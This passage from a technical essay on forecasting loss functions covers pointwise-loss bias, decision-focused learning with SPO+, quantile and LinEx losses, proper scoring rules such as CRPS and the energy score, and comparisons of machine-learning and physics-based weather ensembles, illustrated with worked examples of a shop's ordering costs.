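*The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025) argues more generally that any loss that scores time steps separately has a bias that a better network or training algorithm cannot remove. It defines this bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true joint distribution of the future values and one that has the same distribution at each step but treats the steps as independent.

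For a normal autoregressive series with variance $\sigma^2$ and one-step noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, each extra step adds

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

to the divergence. This is 0.83 nats for the earlier series with coefficient 0.9, 1.96 nats with coefficient 0.99, and zero for pure noise. The paper concludes that more predictable series suffer more bias, and calls this a paradox.

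The divergence is a fair measure of what a pointwise loss leaves untested, but it does not support the claim that this bias limits how accurate a point forecast can be. A pure sine wave is perfectly predictable, so its divergence is unlimited, yet a forecast that continues the wave exactly has a squared error of zero. A network that fails to produce this forecast has excess risk rather than a mismatch between its loss and the requirement.

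The paper's experiments are better evidence about how networks learn. A transformer trained on squared error produced distorted sine waves, while training on the size and phase of each wave produced clean ones. Another experiment enlarged the predictable part of a series while keeping the noise the same, and the network's error grew relative to the lowest attainable error. The paper attributes this growth to the loss, but any network that misses a fixed share of the predictable part would show the same pattern. If the lowest attainable error is 1 and the network misses 1% of the predictable variance, its error rises from 1.01 to 2 as that variance rises from 1 to 100.

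The proposed remedy compares waves by absolute difference, with extra weight on the larger ones. It improved results in 55 of 60 comparisons across five networks and six datasets. With one transformer, it reduced average squared error by 5.2% and average absolute error by 5.0% over 11 datasets. Among the methods compared there, it ranked first in 31 of 44 tests on absolute error but only 17 on squared error. One would expect this pattern if using absolute differences had moved some forecasts towards a median.

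### Results that squared error cannot show

The next table sorts these losses by the forecast they reward when the model is flexible and data are plentiful.

| Loss | Best forecast | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| DILATE | Usually one plausible path | Changes the target |
| FreDF and the Procrustean remedy | The mean for symmetric distributions, otherwise often something else | Mostly changes learning |
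| TransDF and DBLoss, with squared error | The mean | Changes learning |
| RI-Loss, with a separate noise series | The mean | Changes learning |

*The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* and *vLinear* evaluate their losses by squared and absolute error, as most papers on forecasting benchmarks do. A lower squared error on new data is an improvement, but it does not show that the forecasts climb as steeply as real demand or peak at the right hour. A loss that helped meet such a requirement would often raise the squared error, as DILATE did, and would then rank lower on a benchmark.

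A designer who wants steeper evening climbs should therefore measure the climbs directly. If the mean is the right target but training is slow or unstable, losses that keep the mean as their target are worth trying.

### From ordering costs to a loss

When the requirement is a cheap decision, the designer can use the cost of that decision as the loss. Take the shop whose weekly demand is 1, 2 or 10 units, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose that each unit short costs the shop 4 and each unit left over costs 1. For an order $z$ and demand $y$, the cost is

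$$4\,(y-z)_+ + (z-y)_+ .$$

An order of 10 leaves 9 units over with probability 0.3 and 8 with probability 0.3, so its expected cost is $2.7+2.4=5.1$.

| Order | Expected cost of leftovers | Expected cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.10 | 0 | **5.1** |
| 4.9 (the mean) | 2.04 | 8.16 | 10.2 |
| 2 (the median) | 0.30 | 12.80 | 13.1 |

A shop that orders the mean pays twice as much as it needs to, even if it forecasts the mean perfectly. The cost formula is five times the quantile loss at level 0.8, so training on either one leads to the same forecast.

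### Decision-focused learning and SPO+

Other decisions involve many forecasts at once. A delivery company chooses a route from uncertain travel times, and a factory chooses a production schedule from uncertain power prices. Let $c$ be the list of true costs per unit, $w$ a plan and $S$ the set of possible plans, so that a plan's total cost is $c\cdot w$. The user picks $w^*(\hat c)$, the cheapest plan according to the forecast $\hat c$. The regret is the extra amount this plan costs in reality:

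$$c\cdot w^*(\hat c)-c\cdot w^*(c).$$

Decision-focused learning trains the forecasting model to reduce the regret instead of the forecast error. The difficulty is that a small change in the forecast usually leaves the plan unchanged, so the regret gives training no slope to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas addressed this with a substitute loss called SPO+ (SPO stands for "smart predict, then optimize"):

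$$\max_{w\in S}\bigl\{(c-2\hat c)\cdot w\bigr\}+2\hat c\cdot w^*(c)-c\cdot w^*(c).$$

It is never smaller than the regret, and it is convex, so training on it cannot get stuck in a poor forecast when the costs are a linear function of the model's parameters. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model forecasts the costs $\hat c$.
2. The algorithm finds the best plan for the true costs $c$.
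3. It finds the best plan for the adjusted costs $2\hat c-c$, which double the forecast's error.
4. If the adjusted plan uses too much of something, training raises its forecast cost. If the plan uses too little, training lowers it.

For example, a company can buy a unit of power from supplier A at a fixed price of 5 or from supplier B at a price it has to forecast. B's price turns out to be 7.

| Forecast price of B | Supplier chosen | Regret | SPO+ loss | Squared error |
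|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5.5 | A | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 6 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | A | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The forecast of 12 has the largest squared error, although it leads to the right choice. SPO+ gives that forecast no penalty, but penalises forecasts on the wrong side of 5, or on the right side by too little.

With costs of this form, the plan with the lowest expected cost depends only on the mean of $c$, so a perfect squared-error forecast leads to the best decisions. Decision-focused learning can help only when the model is imperfect, by moving its errors to places where they do not change the plan. The shop's cost, by contrast, is not proportional to demand, and even a perfect forecast of the mean leads it to order too little.

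Minimising the substitute can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose B's price is 4 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4. Its mean is 6, so the company should buy from A. The forecast with the lowest expected SPO+ loss is 4.5, which makes the company buy from B and pay 1 more on average. The guarantee that SPO+ leads to the best decision assumes, among other conditions, that the distribution is symmetric around its mean. When prices are skewed, the designer should check the real cost of the decisions as well as the training loss.

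The choice of measure seems to matter in time-series forecasting. *Goal-Oriented Time-Series Forecasting* (Fechete, Sana and colleagues, 2026) points to two forecasting competitions, on renewable-energy scheduling and retail sales, in which accuracy was a poor predictor of success in the final task.

### Choosing the important range after training

To build a loss from one decision, the designer must know that decision before training. Fechete and colleagues wanted a model that users could adapt later. Their example is a mobile-phone network in which one application needs forecasts of quiet periods so that it can switch equipment off, while another needs forecasts of both quiet and busy periods.

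They divide the possible values into ranges. At each training step, the model receives the past and a randomly chosen range. It forecasts the values and estimates the probability that they will fall within that range. The forecast error counts fully if the outcome $y$ is inside the range and less the further away it is:

$$\text{weight}=\exp\bigl(-\nu\,\max(0,\ |y-\text{midpoint}|-\text{half-width})\bigr).$$

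After training, the user can name a range of interest without retraining the model. The method takes the forecasts for all training ranges that overlap that range, then either averages them, weighted by the estimated probabilities, or uses only the most probable one.

The best version of this method reduced one transformer's average absolute error by 56% on mobile-network data, 46% on weather, 42% on road traffic and 7% on electricity. Results varied between models, however, and another transformer's error on electricity roughly tripled with the new method.

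These percentages exaggerate the benefit because they measure each range's error only on outcomes that fell within that range. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, since naming the range gives the model information about the outcome. If the shop asks about demand above 5, the best answer is 10, but demand reaches 10 in only 40% of weeks, so the answer is useful only with its probability. If the shop asks about all values, and the model forecasts 1.5 for the low range and 10 for the high one, the average weighted by their probabilities is $0.6\times1.5+0.4\times10=4.9$, which is the ordinary mean.

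A test on a decision is more convincing. Fechete and colleagues used the forecasts to decide when a mobile-network cell could sleep. The error in the cell's sleeping time fell to a third of its earlier value, and the error in the energy saved fell from 950 to 337 watts.

### When training on the evaluation loss does worse

Hansen and Dumitrescu (2020), in *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?*, show that training a model on the evaluation loss can waste data. The designer can instead fit a full probability model by maximum likelihood, then calculate the best forecast for the evaluation loss from the fitted distribution. If the model has the right form, no standard method does better in large samples.

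In an earlier draft, *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective* (2013), they worked this out for a loss called LinEx. With $x$ as the outcome minus the forecast, it is

$$L_c(x)=\frac{e^{cx}-cx-1}{c^2}.$$

For positive $c$, the LinEx penalty grows exponentially when the forecast is too low but only about linearly when it is too high. The best forecast is $\frac1c\ln\mathbb E[e^{cY}]$, which equals $\mu+c\sigma^2/2$ when $Y$ is normally distributed. A designer can estimate the first formula by averaging $e^{cY}$ over past data, which is the same as training on LinEx, or estimate the mean and variance and put them into the second formula.

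The next table compares each method's extra loss from estimation error, for normal data with variance 1. A ratio below 1 means that maximum likelihood does better.

| Asymmetry $c$ | Ratio with 100 observations | Ratio with 1,000 | Limit for large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

At $c=2$, the few largest observations dominate the average of $e^{2Y}$, so the direct estimate is unstable. An estimate based on the mean and variance makes better use of the rest of the data.

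The advantage disappears if the assumed distribution is wrong. Hansen and Dumitrescu repeated the exercise with a million observations from distributions that were nearly normal. At $c=2$, a departure from normality that moved the likelihood-based forecast by 0.004 raised the ratio to 1.24, and one that moved it by 0.014 raised the ratio to 17.6. With so much data, the direct method has very little random error, so even a small permanent error in the likelihood-based forecast has a large effect on the ratio.

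The shop is a simpler example. If it assumes that demand is normal, with the correct mean of 4.9 and variance of 17.49, it estimates the 80th percentile as about 8.4. Ordering that amount costs 6.7 a week, compared with 5.1 for the best order. Hansen and Dumitrescu found the same pattern in volatility forecasting. Training on the evaluation loss did better when the probability model was too simple, and maximum likelihood did better with a more flexible model.

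Training on the right loss can also bring no clear gain when the model is known to be crude. González-Rivera, Lee and Yoldas (2007), in *Optimality of the RiskMetrics VaR model*, tested a method that banks use for value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. The method estimates the variance of returns $Y_t$ from

$$\sigma_t^2=\lambda\,\sigma_{t-1}^2+(1-\lambda)\,Y_{t-1}^2$$

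and multiplies $\sigma_t$ by a constant to get the 1% quantile. The only parameter to train is $\lambda$. RiskMetrics chose it by squared error in the variance, although the quantile loss is the natural measure for value-at-risk.

The choice of loss sometimes changed $\lambda$ a lot. For ten-day returns on the NASDAQ share index, it was 0.98 with squared error and 0.83 with the quantile loss in one version of the model. But training on the quantile loss did not systematically improve the forecasts. In 1,000 one-day forecasts for each of nine series of share indices, currencies and bond yields, assuming normal returns, it gave a lower quantile loss than training on squared error for only two series. The differences ranged from about 6% worse to 5% better. One plausible reason is that only about ten of 1,000 days fall below a 1% quantile, so the quantile loss provides little information about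 where that quantile lies, whereas squared error uses the size of every day's move.

Training on the evaluation loss therefore makes the most sense when there is plenty of data in the range where the loss is sensitive, and when the designer doubts the assumed distribution. The first condition is much easier to meet for the shop's 80th percentile than for a bank's 1% quantile. If data are scarce and tests on later data support the assumed distribution, maximum likelihood is the better choice. The designer can often try both and compare them on the evaluation loss.

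### Users whose decisions differ

Training on one user's costs can make a forecast worse for other users. Suppose a second shop has the same demand but sells fresh food, so each unit left over costs 4 and each unit short costs 1. Its best order is the 20th percentile of demand, which is 1 unit, at an expected cost of 3.9. If it orders 10 units, the first shop's forecast, its expected cost is 20.4. If either shop ordered the mean, its expected cost would be 10.2, which is higher than with its best order.

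The second shop cannot work out its own order from the number 10. A supplier that serves both shops could train a separate model for each, but it would need to retrain whenever costs changed. Hansen and Dumitrescu see an advantage in fitting a probability model, because one fitted model can serve many purposes. Each shop can then apply its own costs to the same distribution, if the distribution is accurate in the part that matters to its decision.

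## Training whole distributions instead of single values

The two shops at the end of the last section need different orders, but each can work out its own from the same predictive distribution. An accurate distribution therefore removes much of the mismatch described so far, because the model's designer no longer has to guess which summary each user needs.

Training a model to forecast a whole distribution requires a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if no other distribution gives an equally low expected loss.

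### Three scoring rules

The logarithmic score is the log loss from earlier sections, $-\ln p(y)$. The first shop's demand is 1, 2 or 10 units with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If it sells 2 units, the correct forecast scores $-\ln 0.3=1.20$. Probability placed on nearby values does not improve the score. For a continuous quantity, $p(y)$ is a probability density, and many models that generate random samples have no formula for it.

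The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares cumulative probabilities. With $F(u)$ as the forecast probability of an outcome of at most $u$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(u)-\mathbf 1\{y\le u\}\bigr)^2\,du .$$

This is the threshold-weighted score from the section on rare extremes, with equal weight on every threshold. Suppose again that the shop sells 2 units. Between 1 and 2, $F$ is 0.3 and the indicator is 0. Between 2 and 10, $F$ is 0.6 and the indicator is 1. Everywhere else the two are equal, so

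$$\mathrm{CRPS}=1\times0.3^2+8\times(0.6-1)^2=0.09+1.28=1.37 .$$

The CRPS is in units of demand and averages 2.13 over the three possible outcomes. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error, which averages at least 3.50 for this shop.

The same score can be written with two independent draws from the forecast, $X$ and $X'$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'| .$$

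For the shop this gives $3.50-2.13=1.37$ again. A model that can only generate samples can estimate both terms. The energy score extends the formula to many values at once, such as a whole day or a whole map, by using the straight-line distance between vectors:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert .$$

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Forecasters often describe their aim as "maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) adopts this phrase from earlier work by Gneiting. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and it can be measured without knowing the outcomes.

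The table shows three forecasts of the autoregressive series with coefficient 0.9, one step ahead.

| Forecast | Width of the 90% range | Outcomes inside it | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run distribution every time | 3.3 | 90% | 0.56 |
| Correct mean and spread | 1.4 | 90% | **0.25** |
| Correct mean, half the spread | 0.7 | 59% | 0.27 |

The first two forecasts are both calibrated, but the second is sharper because it uses the latest value. The third is badly overconfident, yet its CRPS is close to the best. A low CRPS therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is calibrated, and the designer still has to count how many outcomes fall inside the stated ranges.

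### Weather models that generate ensembles

Weather forecasting is the largest test of this approach. Weather services have run ensembles of their physics-based models for decades. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, credit Google DeepMind's GenCast as the first machine-learning model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physical ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model that refines random noise in repeated passes until it becomes one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead.

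Newer models produce each step in a single pass and train directly on CRPS. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe ECMWF's version, which the centre has run operationally since July 2025. During training, the network makes two or four forecasts from the same starting state, using different random numbers for each. With two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a correction for the small size of the ensemble, the loss at each point is

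$$\tfrac12|x_1-y|+\tfrac12|x_2-y|-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2| .$$

This is zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance to the nearer one. The network can't keep the loss at zero by always putting one forecast on each side of the outcome, because it draws them independently. But if $x_1$ is exactly right, $x_2$ can take any value without changing the loss, so ECMWF gives this corrected score a weight of 95% and the ordinary CRPS 5%.

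In forecasts from February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS improved on the physical ensemble by 5% to 20% for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, but it was often worse above about 16 km. Its maps kept their fine detail throughout the 15-day forecasts, while a version trained on squared error lost detail as lead time increased.

Alet and colleagues built FGN, the model behind Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. Its CRPS was 6.5% lower than GenCast's on average, and lower for 99.9% of combinations of variable, height and lead time. They also measured the spread–skill ratio, which is the standard deviation of the ensemble divided by the root mean squared error of its average. A calibrated ensemble should have a ratio of 1, and FGN's stayed close to 1 at all lead times.

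### Comparisons with physical ensembles in 2026

*Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) compares two 50-member ensembles, the operational AIFS ensemble and ECMWF's physical one, over 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026.

| Measure | AIFS ensemble | Physical ensemble |
|---|---|---|
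| Grid spacing | 28 km | 9 km |
| Skill above the surface | Better, by up to two days of lead time in the tropics | Lower |
| Spread compared with error, wind at 500 hPa | Much too wide at first, best of the two after about day 10 | Roughly right, but too narrow in the tropics at first |
| Power spectrum of wind, day 10 | Almost the same as the physical model's | Reference |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Smaller errors, worth 12 to 36 hours of lead time | Larger errors |
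| Peak wind of tropical cyclones | 12–15 m/s too weak | 5–8 m/s too weak |

The similar spectra are good evidence that training on a distributional loss avoids the smoothing. Polichtchouk and colleagues attribute the weak cyclones to the coarser grid. But the AIFS ensemble was also overconfident about peak wind, with a spread much smaller than its error, and a coarser grid alone would not cause that. Its distribution was therefore wrong for the storms that matter most to emergency planners.

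Surface wind is another weak point for the AIFS ensemble. Kocsis and Baran checked forecasts against observations at 9,246 weather stations from September to November 2025. The AIFS ensemble's CRPS was about 4% higher than the physical ensemble's at every lead time. Both ensembles had too little spread, and both scored worse than a forecast made from each station's 50 most recent observations. A statistical correction fitted to the previous 60 days lowered both ensembles' CRPS well below that benchmark's for the first week and a half and removed most of the difference between them. Training with a proper score had not made the AIFS ensemble calibrated at individual stations, partly because a grid cell's average wind differs from the wind at one mast.

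*Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (Bonte and Vannitsem, 2026) compares patterns of uncertainty instead of scoring each place separately. At long lead times, combinations of the 50 members' deviations from the average forecast could account for about half of that forecast's squared error in both ensembles, compared with about a fifth for random patterns with the same power spectrum. The patterns covered by the two ensembles overlapped only partly, so Bonte and Vannitsem suggest that combining the ensembles could add useful information.

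*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN's successor had a CRPS about 10% lower above the surface than that of the second version of the AIFS ensemble, in the first week of forecasts made in July and August 2026.

### Two proper scores can disagree

Strictly proper scores all have the same best forecast but can rank imperfect ones differently, just as consistent losses for a single value can. If two forecasters both misjudge the shop's demand, the first may do better on one score and the second on another.

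| Forecast probabilities of 1, 2 and 10 units | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| True: 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.13 |
| Forecaster A: 0.59, 0.01, 0.40 | 1.91 | **2.21** |
| Forecaster B: 0.41, 0.41, 0.18 | **1.22** | 2.53 |

Forecaster A confuses 1 unit with 2, which adds little to its CRPS because the values are close together. The log score penalises A heavily for giving a 1% chance to something that happens 30% of the time. Forecaster B understates the chance of a large sale. The first shop, which orders the 80th percentile, would order 10 units using A's forecast and 2 using B's, at expected costs of 5.1 and 13.1. CRPS therefore gives the better ranking for that shop, but B is better for someone who needs the chance of selling exactly 2 units.

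Kocsis and Baran found such a reversal in their corrected wind forecasts. One method fitted a bell curve cut off at zero, and the other estimated each quantile separately. The bell curve had the lower CRPS over the first three days, but the separate quantiles had the lower quantile loss at the 5% level on every day and better calibration overall. For those three days, a user worried about calm weather at a wind farm would choose the separate quantiles despite their higher CRPS.

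### The same hourly forecasts with different totals

Weather models usually compute CRPS separately for every place, time and variable, then average. The average doesn't measure how the values depend on one another. Suppose that either 0 or 10 mm of rain will fall in each of the next two hours, with equal chance, and that a drain overflows if the total exceeds 15 mm. Three forecasts give the same distribution for each hour, called its marginal, but differ in how the rain in one hour depends on the rain in the other.

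| Forecast | CRPS for each hour | Possible totals | Chance of overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hours the same | 2.5 | 0 or 20 mm | 50% |
| Hours independent | 2.5 | 0, 10 or 20 mm | 25% |
| Hours always opposite | 2.5 | 10 mm | 0% |

For each hour, $F$ is one half between 0 and 10 mm, so the CRPS is $10\times0.5^2=2.5$ whether it rains or not. The three forecasts score the same on every possible day, so no amount of data could separate them. As with the pointwise risk across series, this is because each term of the average depends on only one marginal. The exact conditional mean was the only minimiser of the pointwise risk, but a model can reach the lowest possible average CRPS and still be wrong about the drain.

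In *EnScale* (2025), a study of methods that add local detail to climate simulations, one benchmark method had a good CRPS at individual points but scored badly on the highest value in each patch of 10 by 10 points.

The energy score can distinguish the three rain forecasts. If the two hours really are always the same, its expected value is 3.5 for the first forecast, 4.3 for the second and 6.5 for the third. But it can be very insensitive to less extreme errors. Suppose two quantities are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Forecasting them as independent raises the expected energy score by less than 1%, from 0.871 to 0.879, but understates the standard deviation of their total by 18%, giving 1.41 instead of 1.73. Ordinary differences between training runs could easily hide a penalty that small.

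One remedy is to score small groups of neighbouring points together. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares the same network trained on pointwise CRPS, on an energy score for the whole map, and mainly on energy scores for each point and its neighbours. Forecast skill was broadly similar, though in the tropics the network trained mainly on local scores did somewhat better and the one trained on the global score somewhat worse. A local score can't detect wrong links between distant places, so the researchers added a small global term to the local training objective.

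### Artefacts in individual forecasts

The blind spot causes visible faults in forecasts. Alet and colleagues found faint honeycomb patterns in some of FGN's maps that match the network's internal mesh. Rasp and colleagues report similar hexagons in WeatherNext 3, most clearly in rainfall and in forecasts for weather stations. WeatherNext 3's station temperatures also jump every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers, and a single ensemble member can be too warm or too cold across the whole globe. The ensemble's quantiles are largely free of these faults.

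A controlled comparison in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) links such faults to the loss. A climate model trained on pointwise CRPS alone produced too much fine-scale variation in rainfall, and the noise spread to other variables as the model ran on its own outputs. Giving 10% of the weight to an energy score for each wavelength suppressed the noise. *Vernier* (2026) describes a local surface weather model whose wind maps showed the outlines of fields on the ground. A spectral term greatly weakened these artefacts but slightly reduced the accuracy of the wind.

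*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports the opposite fault, too little fine-scale variation. Both faults can occur under pointwise CRPS because it does not constrain the correlations between points. The variances at individual points determine a map's total variance, but the correlations determine how that total is divided between broad and fine scales. With this loss, the correlations depend on the network's design and its source of randomness.

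Adding a proper spectral score keeps the true distribution optimal, since a weighted sum of proper scores is also proper. The added score only rules out some of the wrong distributions that previously scored as well as the true one.

The network's design can also help it learn what the designer wanted but the training loss doesn't require. FGN trains only on marginals, yet it beat GenCast, which trains on whole maps, by 8.7% on averages over areas and 7.5% on the highest values within them. A version with a smaller network and no training on longer sequences still beat GenCast on almost every measure. Alet and colleagues think FGN does well because only 32 random numbers drive all 87 million outputs at each step. Distant places therefore can't vary independently, and learning the real links between them may be the easiest way to get every marginal right. They stress that this is an intuition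 and not a guarantee.

### Choosing what to report

Even a perfect joint distribution leaves a choice to make. For example, the earlier spike of 12 units will occur in one of three hours, each equally likely.

| Report | Values for the three hours | Sum | A user it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | Someone buying fuel for the whole period |
| Median | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Someone who pays for each unit of hourly error |
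| 90th percentile | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | Someone who needs enough capacity in any given hour |
| One sampled path | 12, 0, 0, for example | 12 | Someone testing a schedule on a realistic day |

All four reports are correct, but each would be unsuitable for at least one of the other users. Any single value taken from the distribution is also still subject to the conflict between accuracy and realism that Green and colleagues described.

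Means can also disagree with each other when the quantities are linked by a ratio. Hu and Kang give an example with two equally likely scenarios, 10 unemployed in a labour force of 100 or 40 in a labour force of 200. The unemployment rate is 10% or 20%, so its mean is 15%. But the mean number of unemployed divided by the mean labour force is 25/150, or 16.7%. Someone who needs the figures in one table to agree can publish whole scenarios, since each is consistent, or report two of the means and derive the third figure from them.

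How well proper scoring solves the problem depends on what the user needs. *Lossless Compression* proposes the log score as the measure of a good model, which comes close to saying that proper scoring is enough. This is nearly right for forecasting a single future quantity, if the predicted distribution is accurate. Someone still has to choose how to summarise the distribution, but that choice moves from the designer, who has to make it before training, to users who know how much harm different errors would do them.

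The designer still has to choose what to score when a quantity depends on several values together. The owner of the drain cannot calculate the chance of overflow from two correct hourly forecasts, whichever summary they pick. The designer has to know about the drain early enough to score two-hour totals, or at least to test them before releasing the model.
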